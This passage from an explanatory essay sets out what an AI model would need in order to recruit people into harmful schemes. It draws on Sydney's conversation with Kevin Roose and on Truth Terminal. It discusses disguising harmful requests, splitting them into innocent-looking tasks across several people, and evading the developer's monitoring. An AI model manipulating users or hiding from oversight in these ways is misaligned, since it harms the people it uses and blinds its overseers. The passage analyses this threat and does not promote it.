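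Next, the model would have to ask for something specific and harmful and get it. The requests on record were for recognition, affection, money and continued existence, all of which people can grant and still feel kind. A request to copy secret files or damage equipment would be far more likely to end that feeling and the person's cooperation, unless the model could disguise its purpose or split the work into innocent-looking tasks for several people. The model would also have to detect when an approach was failing and change it, which Sydney failed to do with Roose.

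Finally, the model would have to keep whoever runs it from interfering. Microsoft, OpenAI and Ayrey could all read what their systems wrote and change or stop them. A model that asked thousands of users for help with a crime would leave thousands of records on its developer's computers. It would have to avoid the developer's monitoring, unless the developer was careless or complicit.

No single model needs all these abilities if a person supplies some of them. The hackers who took over Ayrey's X account to sell a fake coin supplied the goal, the deception and the wallet. Truth Terminal's jokes had built an audience that was ready to buy.
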